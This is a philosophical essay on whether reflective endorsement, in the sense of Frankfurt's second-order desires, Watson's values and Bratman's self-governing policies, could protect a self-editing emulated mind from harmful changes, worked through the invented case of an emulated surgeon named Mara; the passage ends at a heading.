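# Second-order desires and reflective endorsement as a check on self-modification

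## Desires about desires, and minds that can edit both

A second-order desire is a desire about another desire. Someone who wants a cigarette has a first-order desire, a desire to do or have something. If she also wishes that she did not want cigarettes, that wish is a second-order desire. Since the early 1970s, philosophers have used this distinction to explain what makes a desire a person's own rather than something that merely happens in her. On one influential family of views, a desire is truly hers when she wants to have it, or when she would still approve of it after thinking about it and where it came from. Approval that survives such thinking is called reflective endorsement.

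People judge their desires far more easily than they change them. A smoker may condemn her craving for twenty years and still have it. A mind running on a computer could be different, because anyone who can edit its data can edit the mind, and the mind itself might have that access. It could then delete a craving in an afternoon. It could just as easily delete a scruple, or the attitude that would have made it object to the deletion. The question here is whether a mind's own endorsement could protect it from harmful changes of this kind.

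### Frankfurt's persons and wantons

The vocabulary of second-order desires goes back to Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt argues that persons differ from other creatures in the structure of their will, particularly in their capacity to want to have, or not to have, certain desires. He doesn't define persons by species, since members of a non-human species could in principle be persons and some human beings might not be. Wanting and choosing are not enough to make a creature a person, since many animals want things and a few appear to deliberate.

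Frankfurt uses "want" broadly. A person may want something without feeling drawn to it, without knowing that she wants it, or while wanting something else much more, so a list of her desires tells us little about what she will do. He reserves the word "will" for the desire that actually moves a person to act, or would move her if she acted. A will in this sense differs from an intention, because someone may firmly intend one thing and do another when a rival desire proves stronger.

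Second-order desires come in a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, a person wants to have a desire but not to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to feel some inclination to take the drug, but he doesn't want to take it, and he may sensibly arrange things so that he can't. In the stronger form, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, a person wants a particular first-order desire to be their will. For example, a man who wants to concentrate on his work may also want that desire to govern what he does.

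Frankfurt holds that second-order volitions are essential to being a person. He calls a creature that has first-order desires but no second-order volitions a wanton. He counts very young children and all non-human animals with desires as wantons, and thinks adults act wantonly some of the time. A wanton may reason very well about how to get what he wants, and may put off one satisfaction for the sake of another, but he does not care which of his desires moves him.

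Frankfurt brings out the difference with a set of drug addicts who share the same physical condition and the same irresistible craving.

- The unwilling addict hates his addiction and fights it, always without success. He has two conflicting first-order desires, to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be his will. By forming this volition he makes one of the desires "more truly his own" and withdraws from the other. Frankfurt's name for this is identification, and it is why the addict can sensibly complain that a force other than his own drives him to the drug, even though the craving is, literally, his.
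- The wanton addict may feel the same two desires. It never occurs to him to ask which of them he wants to act on. Whichever is stronger wins, and he has no stake in the result.
- The willing addict is delighted with his condition. If the craving began to fade, he would take steps to revive it.

Frankfurt uses these cases to support an account of freedom of the will. Freedom of action is, roughly, the freedom to do what one wants to do, and freedom of the will is likewise the freedom to have the will one wants. A person exercises it by bringing his will into line with his second-order volitions, and feels its absence when the two conflict or when he knows that they agree only by luck. The unwilling addict's will is not free, because it is not the will he wants. The wanton lacks free will by default, since he has no preference about what his will should be. The willing addict has the will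 he wants, yet his will is not free, because the craving would move him even if he wanted otherwise. Frankfurt nonetheless holds that the willing addict takes the drug freely and of his own free will, and that he may be morally responsible for taking it, since the craving moves him partly because he wants it to.

Frankfurt sets no standard for second-order volitions. They need not be moral judgements, and a person may form one capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake. He also does not think freedom of the will requires effort. Some people who want to be kind are moved by kindness without forethought or self-control, while others who want to be kind find themselves acting nastily. Freedom of the will comes easily to the first group, but they are no less free.

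### Emulations and the tools of self-modification

An emulation, or upload, is a working copy of a particular human brain that runs on a computer. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match the outputs of the system it models, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation of the diarist would consult the memory itself, or report that there was none. In September 2026, Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody had uploaded even a fly. The largest piece of human brain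 that researchers had mapped down to its synapses measured about one cubic millimetre, according to Zanichelli and colleagues' survey a year earlier.

Zanichelli and colleagues leave aside whether a copy would be conscious or keep the original's personality. In the thought experiments that follow, it is conscious and does keep her personality. The emulated person still wants things, and it still bothers her that she wants some of them, just as it did when she had a body.

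How far such a person could change herself depends on her tools. The philosopher Peter Suber's *Saving Machines From Themselves* (2002) sorts tools of self-modification by how deeply and how precisely they can change a mind. Caffeine makes a shallow change, sharpening attention for an hour or two without altering the structure of the mind. Suber's examples of deep changes include permanently blocking recall of chosen memories, instantly believing whatever one wishes, and developing a second personality. Crude tools such as brain surgery and precise ones such as programming can both make shallow or deep changes. Human beings have always had crude tools for making deep changes, but no being had precise ones until programmable machines appeared.

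Suber wrote about an imagined artificial person whose mind arises from code that it can read and revise, and he expected humans to face the same questions once their own tools were precise enough. Brain emulation is one way this could happen, because a person's neurons and their connections would be stored as values that someone could overwrite. Here, "edit" means a direct change, made by anyone, to whatever realises a desire or an attitude, without going through persuasion or habit. On Suber's view, a machine that asks another machine to reprogram it is still modifying itself.

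A mind that can edit its own code precisely may still not know which edits to make. Suber thinks that a machine could probably work out how to enlarge its memory, but he doubts that it could learn to make funnier jokes without a great deal of trial and error. Trial and error on one's own code is about as dangerous as it is in brain surgery, since one misplaced parenthesis might leave the mind unable to see the damage or undo it. Suber argues that a brain-like network would not necessarily be safer. Such networks tend to lose function gradually, but an edit can change the commands that create and run the network as well as the strengths of its connections.

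Suber then applies Frankfurt's two orders of desire to self-editing machines. An alcoholic who wants to drink, but also wants to stop wanting to, usually knows what to do, because programmes such as Alcoholics Anonymous have some record of success. Her difficulty is finding the resolve to do it every day until the new habits are established. A self-editing machine might need long and hard study to find out which changes would reduce the craving, but once it knew, making them would be "an immense but nearly clerical job" that required patience rather than willpower. It could still choose the slower method of discipline if it preferred. Suber concludes that if one measure of freedom is how easily a being can bring its first-order desires into line with its second-order ones, self-editing machines would have more freedom than human beings do.

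Frankfurt's account gives no obvious reason to think less of self-reform because it is easy. The account requires that a person bring her will into agreement with her second-order volitions herself, not by luck, and an edit she makes to produce that agreement seems to qualify. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, given a tool for editing his desires and the knowledge to use it, could have the will he wants within a day.

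### The endorsement check

The same tool could turn the unwilling addict into a willing one, or remove his objection to the addiction. A mind that can edit itself therefore has reason to want a rule about which edits to allow, and Frankfurt's account suggests one. An endorsing attitude is any attitude by which a mind approves or rejects its own desires, including second-order desires, judgements about what is worth wanting, and standing policies about which desires to act on. The endorsement check is a rule that allows an edit only if the mind approves it through its endorsing attitudes.

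The rule is attractive because it lets the unwilling addict delete his craving and stops a dealer from editing him to love the drug. It also does not need a list of the desires a good mind ought to have, and people disagree about what belongs on one. Much of Suber's essay concerns paternalism, the practice of limiting people's freedom for their own good, and whether those who love a self-editing machine may stop it from harming itself. The endorsement check needs no such guardian, because the mind itself holds the veto.

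Reflective endorsement works as a check only if the mind knows what an edit will do. Suber imagines a machine that tries to cure its own migraines, botches the operation, and becomes a being that brings on migraines while still finding them unbearable. The machine approved of a cure, and the check would have passed a cure, but no rule about approval can correct a false description of the edit. This is a serious practical danger. Better knowledge would remove it in principle, but other difficulties would remain even for a mind that understood every edit perfectly.

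One problem with using reflective endorsement as a check on self-modification is that it gives some of a mind's attitudes a veto over the rest, and this privilege needs a justification. A second-order desire is still a desire, and the philosopher Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that it is not clear why its higher order should make it represent the whole person. Frankfurt's concession that a second-order volition may be capricious strengthens this objection.

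Another problem arises when first-order and second-order desires conflict. An alcoholic may want to drink and also want to be rid of that desire, and the check, as stated, takes only the second desire into account. She might have reasons for drinking that her disapproval has kept her from considering. Second-order desires can also conflict with each other, and Frankfurt notes that a person who leaves such a conflict unresolved may end up with no second-order volition. For her, the check would return no verdict. The tool for self-modification does not favor higher-order desires either, since, as Suber points out, it will serve whichever desire is stronger.

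The last difficulty is specific to self-editing minds. The endorsing attitudes are realised in the same brain, or the same data, as everything else in the mind, so an edit can change them too. If an edit alters both a desire and the attitude that would have judged it, the mind before the edit and the mind after it may sincerely disagree about whether to approve the change. The rule that an edit needs the mind's approval does not specify which of them must approve.

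### Mara and three edits

One invented case illustrates all of these difficulties. Mara is an emulated surgeon who now operates through robotic instruments. She wants her colleagues to know which operations were hers and to admire her for them. This craving for recognition often decides what she does, as when she keeps a rare and difficult case for herself and gives a routine one to someone else. She wishes she did not have the craving, and she wants to choose between patients out of concern for them. In Frankfurt's terms, she has a strong first-order desire for recognition, a second-order desire not to have that desire, and a second-order volition that her concern for patients move her instead.

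Mara can edit herself, and three edits are open to her.

- **Edit A** removes the craving. Her wish to be without it stays where it was, with nothing left to oppose.
- **Edit B** removes the wish, together with her preference about which desire should move her in such cases. The craving keeps its old strength, and Mara no longer has any view on whether she wants to have it or to act on it.
- **Edit C** strengthens the craving and puts contentment with it in the place of the wish. If a friend asked her afterwards whether she would rather not care so much about recognition, she would say no and mean it.

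Each edit works exactly as described. None of them changes Mara's skill, her other desires or her memories, so she can still recall having had the craving and having wished it gone. She knows all of this before she chooses. The edits are alternatives, and each would be made to Mara as she is now.

Before any edit, Mara's attitude to her craving is roughly that of Frankfurt's unwilling addict, though her craving need not be irresistible. Edit B would bring her close to the wanton addict, but only with respect to this desire. After Edit C she would resemble the willing addict. Frankfurt doesn't explain how that man came to be delighted with his condition, whereas Mara's contentment would be known to come from the same edit that strengthened her craving.

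## Why a second-order desire should have authority over a first-order one

Anyone who defends the endorsement check must explain why Mara's wish to be rid of her craving should outrank the craving itself. Frankfurt offered several explanations between 1971 and 2004, partly in reply to critics. Each needs to be reassessed when a person can edit the state that is meant to give her authority over herself.

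### Watson's objection

In *Free Agency*, Watson accepts most of Frankfurt's psychology, including the claim that people have desires about their desires, but he denies that sorting desires into orders explains what makes a desire a person's own.

1. When a person's desires conflict, Frankfurt wants to explain how one of them can be more truly hers than the other.
2. His explanation is that she has a second-order volition in favour of one of them.
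3. A second-order volition is itself a desire. What sets it apart is only what it is a desire for.
4. A person may not care which of her desires prevails. Frankfurt's wanton has no such concern about his first-order desires, and someone could be just as indifferent to the outcome among her second-order ones.
5. So the fact that a desire is second-order does not show that she stands behind it. Bringing it into the conflict only adds another contender.

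Frankfurt would say that Mara identifies with her concern for her patients because she wishes to be moved by it. Watson's argument implies that this wish is only another of her desires, so having it doesn't yet show that she identifies with the concern.

Some of the appeal of Frankfurt's view may come from the word "higher". Peeters (2016) distinguishes two senses of the word in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. A second-order desire is higher because its object is another desire. Frankfurt also treats it as higher in authority, but this does not follow, just as a complaint about a judge does not outrank the judge.

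### The regress

Frankfurt could try to support Mara's wish to be rid of the craving with a third-order desire to keep having that wish. But the same question applies to the third-order desire. Either every level needs support from the next, which requires infinitely many desires, or some level needs none, and Frankfurt has to explain why.

In *Autonomy and the split-level self*, Marilyn Friedman (1986) raised a difficulty for this authority. If endorsement makes an attitude a person's own, then a second-order desire that the person has never endorsed is not yet their own, and it is hard to see how it could make a first-order desire their own.

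Suppose that a desire of order *n* is a person's own only if she endorses it through a desire of order *n* + 1 that is also her own. Nobody has infinitely many orders of desire, so each person has a highest order, *N*. She has no desire of order *N* + 1 to endorse her desires of order *N*, so those are not her own. Her desires of order *N* − 1 are then not her own either, and so on down to the first order. By this rule, nobody has any desires of her own. To avoid that result, Frankfurt must let some attitude have authority that doesn't come from a further endorsement.

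A mind that can edit itself could add as many higher-order desires as it liked. Frankfurt remarks that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep people from refusing to identify with any desire until they have formed another one above it. An emulation need not tire, so Mara could write into herself a desire to keep her wish, then a desire to keep that desire, and so on for ten thousand levels. She could add just as many levels above the craving, starting with a wish to have it. The extra levels would not help her choose between the wish and the craving.

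### The commitment that resounds

Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971 and argued that a person can end the series without cutting it off arbitrarily. When she identifies decisively with a first-order desire, he wrote, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. He returns to the man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to move him, and supposes that the man wants this without reservation or conflict. If asked whether he wants to want this, the man can properly reply that the question does not arise. He has already decided that no question about his volition remains at any level, so his reply does not show indifference. Frankfurt thought it mattered little whether one described this as an endless series of confirming desires, implicit in the commitment, or as the point at which further questions lose their sense.

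Watson replied with a dilemma. If "decisive" only means that the person refuses to consider desires of any higher order, then stopping there is arbitrary. If the act of commitment gives a desire its standing, then the order of the desire does not explain that standing. A person can also commit herself directly to a course of action, without forming any desire about her desires.

Adrian Piper argues in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* that no one can decide whether a question remains open, because that depends on the matter itself. If someone has left the matter unresolved or examined it poorly, it will still trouble a careful observer, however firmly she has made up her mind. Piper adds that lacking the stamina to keep evaluating oneself does not give authority to the last desire one happened to reach.

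An editing tool makes this objection more pressing, because someone could install the kind of decisiveness Frankfurt describes. Suppose that Edit C gave Mara, along with her contentment, an unreserved commitment to being moved by the craving. If asked whether she wants to want recognition, she would say that the question does not arise, as the man does about his work. Frankfurt's 1971 paper does not restrict how a person comes by her second-order volitions, and he later held to this even for people who have been manipulated, so it would be hard for him to object that Mara found this commitment in herself and never made it. She would have stopped asking whether recognition deserves such a place in a surgeon's life, but the question would be as open after the edit as before it.

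### Checking a sum

In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt conceded that his talk of resounding had been "terribly obscure" (quoted in Peeters). He still thought Watson was wrong to call the stopping point arbitrary, and defended it with an analogy from arithmetic.

Frankfurt compares reviewing one's desires to checking a sum. Someone who adds a column of figures could check the total, then check the check, without end, but she has good grounds for stopping if her results agree and she has no reason to expect that another attempt would disagree. Frankfurt thinks a person can likewise stop reviewing a desire when she finds no conflict or doubt and expects none, and that her decision to stop makes the desire fully hers.

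In his lecture notes *Identification* (2009), the philosopher Richard Holton argues that Frankfurt conflates closing an inquiry, as the adder does when she stops checking her sum, with taking sides between conflicting desires, where a person embraces one and makes the other an "outlaw". Frankfurt's example of such a conflict, which Peeters discusses, is a man who wants to congratulate an acquaintance on an achievement but notices a spiteful desire to injure him. Siding with the wish to congratulate is different from finding that the results of a calculation agree. Holton also doubts that an adder must expect her answer to survive every later check. She might think more checking isn't worthwhile and still allow that she could one day change her mind.

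Editing exposes a further weakness in the analogy. A column of figures has a correct total, and a careful adder stops because she has reason to think she has found it. In the passage that Holton quotes, Frankfurt says that she can expect endless confirmation from "accurate reviews". Suppose someone edits her so that she always misreads a seven as a one. Every recheck will give the same wrong total, so she has no conflicting results and rightly expects none. Anyone who knows arithmetic can still identify the error, because the correct total does not depend on her.

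After Edit C, Mara would likewise approve of her craving each time she reviewed it, and she could safely predict that she would go on approving. Frankfurt could call these reviews inaccurate only if there were something for them to get right, and he sets no standard for second-order volitions.

Rejecting a desire also means something different when a tool for changing desires is available. Peeters objects that a man who outlaws his spite still has it, and asks whose desire it could be if not his. Frankfurt (2004), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, grants that it is his, as he had granted of the unwilling addict's craving. But a person who outlaws a desire gives it no place in her ranking of what to pursue. Frankfurt argues that a desire does not by itself give anyone a reason to act. She has to decide whether to accept it as a candidate for satisfaction, perhaps a very low-ranking one, or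 to treat it as unacceptable and try to suppress it or get rid of it. An outlawed desire may still overpower her, but it has no rightful authority over her. Human beings usually have to live with the desires they outlaw, whereas Mara could make Edit A.

If a mind deletes the desires it decides against, the order of its decisions matters. Holton imagines someone who decides in favour of desire A over B, B over C, and C over A, and who permanently banishes the loser each time. If she first compares A with B, then B goes, C defeats A, and C survives. If she starts with B and C, then C goes and A survives. If she starts with C and A, then A goes and B survives. She would decide each pair the same way in all three cases, but the desire she ends up with depends on which pair she compares first. A person who noticed this could reconsider a banished desire, but a mind that had deleted it might no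 longer feel any pull from it, and so might see nothing to reconsider.

### Satisfaction

By 1992 Frankfurt had concluded that a further act or attitude could not end the regress, because the same question would arise about it. In *The Faintest Passion* he appealed instead to satisfaction, which is a state of the whole psychic system rather than an attitude. Peeters quotes him as saying that it consists in "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". A satisfied person need not believe that her state is good, approve of it, or intend to keep it. If satisfaction required her approval, she would also have to be satisfied with that approval, and the regress would begin again. The philosopher Michael Bratman, whose own theory replaces higher-order desires with standing policies, describes satisfaction as a structural feature of the mind rather than an additional element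 in it.

On the revised view, a desire is a person's own when she has a higher-order desire in its favour and is satisfied with that higher-order desire. This answers Friedman, because the highest-order attitude needs no further endorsement as long as nothing in the person opposes it. Peeters accepts that this stops the regress but objects to what Frankfurt must accept in order to stop it.

Peeters objects that Frankfurt's notion of satisfaction requires too little. Someone who has no interest in changing her psychic condition looks much like the wanton, who does not care about his. Frankfurt also thinks that being a person involves activity, so it is odd to base it on something that requires a person to do nothing. Peeters takes from the philosopher David Velleman the point that depression can leave someone without the will to change anything. Boredom and laziness can do the same. A depressed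 man who has stopped struggling against his wish to stay in bed may have no inclination to change it, but it seems wrong to conclude that the wish expresses who he is.

James Stacey Taylor argues in *Identification and Quasi-Desires* that Frankfurt's analysis fails because it makes identification depend on a person's attitudes towards her desires. He proposes instead an analysis that he describes as objective and cognitive.

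Frankfurt has a better reply to Peeters than his critics sometimes allow. By identification he means acceptance, and as Holton notes, a person can accept a desire without approving of it or thinking it important. In 2004 Frankfurt says that someone may consent to her desires "in weary resignation", so resignation alone does not refute him. In 1992 he also requires that the absence of restlessness be reflective, meaning that it comes from the person's understanding and evaluation of how things are with her. The wanton's calm fails this test because he has never considered his condition. The depressed man's calm also fails if it comes from his illness and not from anything he has understood about his life. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* argues that critics who demand moral foundations from Frankfurt often miss his aim, which was to show how people avoid passivity in what they care about.

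Peeters doubts that Frankfurt can require reflection. Frankfurt had said that reflexivity needs a hierarchy of attitudes, and it is unclear how the mere absence of a wish to change could supply one. The best answer is probably that the reflection comes first and the absence follows from it. For example, a woman might think hard about her marriage, see its faults, and find that she has no wish to leave. This lack of a wish results from her judgements but is not itself another judgement.

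This requirement is especially important for a mind that can edit itself. Suppose Mara is sometimes uneasy about her wish because she suspects it is only a lesson in modesty her teachers drilled into her. While the unease lasts, she is not satisfied with the wish, and its authority is in doubt. She could think the suspicion through, or she could delete the unease. If satisfaction were only the absence of unease, deleting the unease would work just as well and would give the wish full authority. Deleting her resistance to the craving would likewise give the craving authority, because authority would go to whichever attitude had no opposition left.

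Frankfurt can block this, since he says that the absence of restlessness must not be "deliberately contrived". But applying that condition requires knowing how the calm came about, and Mara could not tell by looking inward, so she would need a record of her edits. The condition is also hard to reconcile with Frankfurt's 2004 claim that what counts is a person's present effort to define and manage herself, not how she came to her present state. It also doesn't cover every case. An editor could leave Mara's restlessness alone and change her understanding of her situation, so that she came to believe that wanting recognition keeps surgeons careful. Her unease would then fade without further interference, and whether the calm had authority would depend on whether the new understanding did.

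### What a person cannot bring herself to will

Frankfurt's other line of thought began before his reply to Watson. In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), he discussed Martin Luther's declaration that he could do no other. Luther was physically able to act otherwise, but he could not bring himself to will it. Frankfurt calls this volitional necessity. Unlike the unwilling addict, a person under volitional necessity accepts the constraint and does not want to overcome it. People often feel that such a constraint makes them more themselves, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt takes it to be the best indication of where a person stands.

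By 2004 love had become the centre of Frankfurt's theory. He argues that the authority of practical reason derives from the authority of love, which he treats as a matter of the will, made up of desires, intentions and commitments. He asks his audience to imagine that a wild desire to kill his beloved son comes over him from nowhere, and that he could satisfy it by firing his pistol. Frankfurt denies that he would then have any reason to shoot, even a weak one outweighed by his other reasons, as is commonly thought. The desire fills him with wholehearted revulsion, and his son's death is not among his goals.

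This bears on Watson's objection because the person does not choose what she loves the way she might choose a commitment. She finds that she cannot will some things, and she can use them as fixed points when she judges her other desires. Frankfurt's *The Reasons of Love* (2004), quoted in Rousse's *Care, Death, and Time in Heidegger and Frankfurt*, traces the most basic things people care about to biology, over which they have little say.

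An emulated mother would have more control over her love for her child than a human mother has. The state that realises her love would be data, so its necessity would no longer rest on the difficulty of changing it, only on her unwillingness to do so. That unwillingness is a real protection, even without a rule against the change. If she cannot bring herself to abandon the child, and she sees that deleting her love would lead her to abandon him, she probably cannot bring herself to delete it.

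The protection has gaps. It doesn't stop other people with access to Mara's data from making edits. It also covers only edits that she recognises as attacks on what she loves, and she might agree to a general reduction in anxiety without seeing that it would also remove her fear for the child. An edit could also create a new necessity. After a stronger version of Edit C, Mara might be unable to will anything that would make her lose recognition, and unwilling to change that. Her condition would then have all of Frankfurt's marks of volitional necessity. He could reply that she does now love recognition, for better or worse, and that the edit has given her a different will. That reply is consistent, but it would do little to reassure someone who wanted protection from Edit C.

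### Valuing something and wanting it

Watson's own proposal drops the hierarchy. He follows Plato in holding that reason is itself a source of motivation. To judge something good is already to want it to some degree, but a person can want something without judging it good at all. For example, a woman feels a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent's face with the racquet. Neither sees anything in favour of the act, not even a small merit that other considerations outweigh.

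Two people's desires for the same thing can differ in their source and role. Watson contrasts a man who thinks his sexual desires are the devil's work with a celibate who thinks abstinence will make for the most fulfilling life. The celibate sees some good in what he gives up and counts it as a loss. The other man's desires are as persistent as anyone's, but he doesn't see even a weak reason to act on them and thinks he loses nothing by refusing.

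Watson then distinguishes a person's valuational system from her motivational system. The valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with her factual beliefs, produces her all-things-considered judgements about what to do. The motivational system is the set of considerations that actually move her. She acts freely to the extent that the two agree. Her values are, roughly, the principles and ends that, when calm and not deceiving herself, she would say make for a good and defensible life.

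This gives Watson a reply to the regress. A person can reject one of her values, but only from the standpoint of others that she keeps. She cannot step back from all of them at once, because she would have no standpoint left from which to judge. So her valuational system does not need support from a higher level. On this account, second-order volitions still exist, but as by-products of a person's values. Mara judges that her patients' needs should decide who operates, and for the same reasons she wants concern for those needs, not the craving, to move her. Her wish can outrank the craving because it rests on a judgement about how to treat patients.

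Watson holds that people normally ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and seldom begin by asking which of their desires should win. Making an edit is itself an action, so Mara can ask whether Edit A is worth making, just as she would ask it of a difficult operation. Watson notes that an unsatisfied desire can cause distress, which is a reason to get rid of the desire, whether by satisfying it or by other means such as tranquillizers or cold showers. Edit A would be a very effective way to get rid of it. But people value some activities only because they have the appetite for them, and they would think it a loss if the appetite went away. Watson mentions the discomfort of imagining a life in which tasteless capsules replace hunger and food. If Mara values the pleasure of a colleague's praise, deleting the craving could take away something she had overlooked.

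The largest difference concerns edits to the endorsing attitudes themselves. On the hierarchical view, replacing Mara's wish with contentment swaps one desire for another, and it is hard to say that anything has gone wrong beyond the change. A value judgement resembles a belief in that a person holds it for reasons and can be mistaken. If someone overwrote Mara's belief about the safe dose of an anaesthetic, she would be confident and wrong. Edit C would corrupt her in a similar way if it made her judge, without ever having had grounds for it, that a surgeon's fame should decide which patients she treats. *Desires... and Beliefs... of One's Own* supports the comparison by arguing that an account of what makes a desire one's own should also work for beliefs, and that an appeal to higher-level approval does not.

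Watson's 1975 account does not supply this safeguard on its own. It defines a person's values as whatever she would coolly and sincerely stand by, and after Edit C Mara might stand by fame in this way. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) groups Watson with Frankfurt among "coherentists", for whom neither the origin nor the content of the higher attitudes matters to self-government. On a rival view, a person's endorsements have authority because of the reasoning behind them, and she must be able to change her mind when she finds good reason to. An edit that installs a judgement but leaves her able to reconsider it does less harm, on this view, than one that also removes that ability.

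Watson notes a related danger. Some desires distort a person's evaluations, so that she thinks the object worth pursuing only while she wants it. Her judgements before and afterwards reveal the distortion, and in a calm moment she regrets it. An edit that permanently strengthened such a desire would remove this test, because the desire would never subside and let her judge calmly.

Frankfurt's deepest disagreement with Watson is over whether a person's judgement of what is best should be decisive. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt suspects that he would go on loving his children even if he somehow concluded that he ought not to seek their well-being, and he denies that this would show him to be alienated from his love. He also describes a mother who judges it best to give up her child but finds that she can't. She may be glad to discover this, and she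 may refuse to treat her earlier measure of what is best as decisive. Watson came some way towards this view in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), where he called his earlier account too rationalistic because a person can fail to care about what she judges to be good.

An editing tool would force a choice between the two accounts. The mother could delete her love, give up the child as she had judged best, and feel no conflict. On Watson's 1975 account, the edit would bring her motivation into line with her values, whereas on Frankfurt's it would destroy the part of her that had the better claim to represent her.

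## Bratman's plans and policies as the endorsing standpoint

On Michael Bratman's theory, the mother who judges it best to give up her child doesn't have to choose between her judgement and her love. She can adopt a policy of giving her child's needs extra weight when she decides what to do, even if she doesn't believe that her child matters more than other children. Bratman calls such a commitment a self-governing policy, and he developed the idea from a theory of how people plan.

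### How plans work

For Bratman, intentions are parts of plans, and plans are usually partial. Someone who decides to take a law degree may not yet know how she will pay for it or what she will specialise in. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman 2017) describes how such a plan works. It settles which degree to take, so she can stop comparing law with medicine. It also leaves her with problems to solve, such as finding the fees, and rules out some solutions, such as a job whose hours clash with lectures.

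Plans, unlike desires, have to be consistent with each other and with what the planner believes. It isn't a mistake for a person to want to live in Lisbon and also want to live in Oslo when she knows she can't do both at once, but it would be a mistake for her to plan to do both at once. Plans also have to be coherent about means and ends. If she intends to take a degree and believes that she must apply by Friday, she must intend to apply by Friday or give up the degree.

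Another norm is stability, which Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* describes as a plan's rational resistance to reconsideration. Often habit, rather than deliberation, settles whether a person reopens a plan. She needs such habits because her time and attention are limited and other people rely on her decisions. An emulation that thought faster might need them less, but its colleagues would still have to know what it was going to do.

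According to Stanford News (2018), Bratman thinks the self-blame people feel after muddling their plans reflects a need to follow norms of consistency, coherence and stability.

### Policies about what counts as a reason

A policy is a plan for a kind of situation, such as always wearing a seat belt. A self-governing policy is a plan for how much weight to give various considerations in deliberation. One of Bratman's examples is a policy of not treating one's desire for revenge as a reason. Someone with this policy may still want revenge badly, but when she decides what to do, she doesn't count satisfying that desire as a point in favour of an action.

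Bratman worked out the connection between such policies and identification in *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000). As the philosopher Christopher Franklin summarises it, a person determines her own decision when a desire causes the decision, she has a self-governing policy of treating that desire as a reason, and she is satisfied with the policy, meaning roughly that her other policies do not undermine it. Bratman later added quasi-policies, such as an ideal of good citizenship. Like a policy, an ideal gives weight to some desires and discounts others, but it isn't an intention, so acting against it does not involve the same strong inconsistency as acting against a policy.

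Mara could adopt a policy instead of making Edit A, which would delete her craving for recognition. Whenever she and a colleague divide up patients, she would give no weight to the recognition an operation would bring her. This would affect less of her life than the deletion, since she could still enjoy praise and let the craving push her to finish a difficult paper. The policy is also easier to undo. If she came to think that patients benefit from having a well-known surgeon, she could change the policy by deciding to, but after Edit A she would need a second edit to get the craving back.

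The disadvantage is that the policy leaves the craving as strong as before, and the craving already often decides what she does. It may also affect her reasoning without being mentioned in it. A review of Bratman's 2007 collection, *Structures of Agency*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a similar difficulty. Bratman claims that a policy against treating the desire for revenge as a reason also excludes reasoning that never mentions the desire, such as "revenge is justified, and this would be revenge". The reviewer doubts this, because the second appeals to a different consideration. Mara might likewise follow her policy exactly while telling herself that rare cases ought to go to the surgeon with the highest standing. A broader policy could exclude standing too, but she would still have to notice when it was affecting her judgement of who was best for the job. Edit A would remove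 the source of such reasoning.

### Why a policy speaks for the person

Watson objected to Frankfurt that a second-order desire is just one more desire competing with a person's others. Bratman accepts this, so he has to show that policies are more than competing desires. His argument draws on a tradition, begun by John Locke, which holds that psychological ties, such as remembering what one did, make someone the same person over time.

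1. A person persists partly because of psychological ties between her attitudes and actions at different times.
2. Some attitudes create these ties through their role, because they refer to the same person at another time. A memory of a wedding refers back to the person who was there. An intention to finish a degree refers forward to the person who will finish it, and when she does, she understands herself as carrying out what she decided earlier.
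3. Beliefs and desires can last just as long as intentions, but lasting for years is different from referring across them.
4. Self-governing policies are especially good at creating such ties, since they are general and shape deliberation on many occasions.
5. So when her policies control which desires move her, the control comes from attitudes that help to make her one person over time. They therefore have the best claim to speak for her.

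Bratman's appeal to policies also ends the regress of higher-order desires, because a policy gets its authority from its role over time and not from a further endorsement.

Franklin objects that an unwilling addict's craving also creates ties across time. A desire is partly defined by its tendency to bring about action, so the craving is connected to what the addict later does. If such ties were enough for identification, the addict would be identified with the desire he disowns. Mara's craving makes the objection harder to dismiss. She wants credit for operations she performed years ago and a reputation that will last after she retires, so her craving may connect more of her career than a policy she adopted last spring does.

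In a 2017 essay separate from his reply to Franklin that year, Bratman holds that a person's whole practical standpoint speaks for her. This standpoint includes her plans and policies, and it must be coherent enough to show where she stands. He can therefore say that the addict's craving lacks authority because it conflicts with the rest of the addict's standpoint. This seems a fair answer for human addicts, but it is less secure for a self-editing mind, because an editor could make the rest of Mara's standpoint agree with the craving.

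Franklin also thinks that Bratman's account excludes too much. In his example, Kevin is torn over how to spend his summer. In a moment of awakening, Kevin judges it best to devote the summer to his family and decides to do so. Franklin considers the decision Kevin's own, although by Bratman's standard Kevin did not identify with the desire to spend the summer that way before he decided. If Franklin is right, a check based on existing policies would reject some good changes. Mara might see after a patient's death that her ambition had become dangerous, while all her settled policies still favoured it.

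Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, describes an unwilling addict who plans. He might save money for the drug, live near his dealer and keep careful appointments, all with stable intentions that he wishes he did not have. Bratman agrees that people can form intentions against their better judgement and feel alienated from what follows, which is one reason he gives the central role to self-governing policies. Bratman could say that the addict plans around his craving as he would plan around bad weather. Hinchman's broader disagreement is about identity. He doubts that anyone is under a "metaphysical imperative" to maintain her identity through time, and he separates whether she remains the same person from whether her action over that time is a single performance. On his view, overwriting Mara's policies might spoil something she was in the middle of doing without making her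 a different person.

### Governing oneself over time

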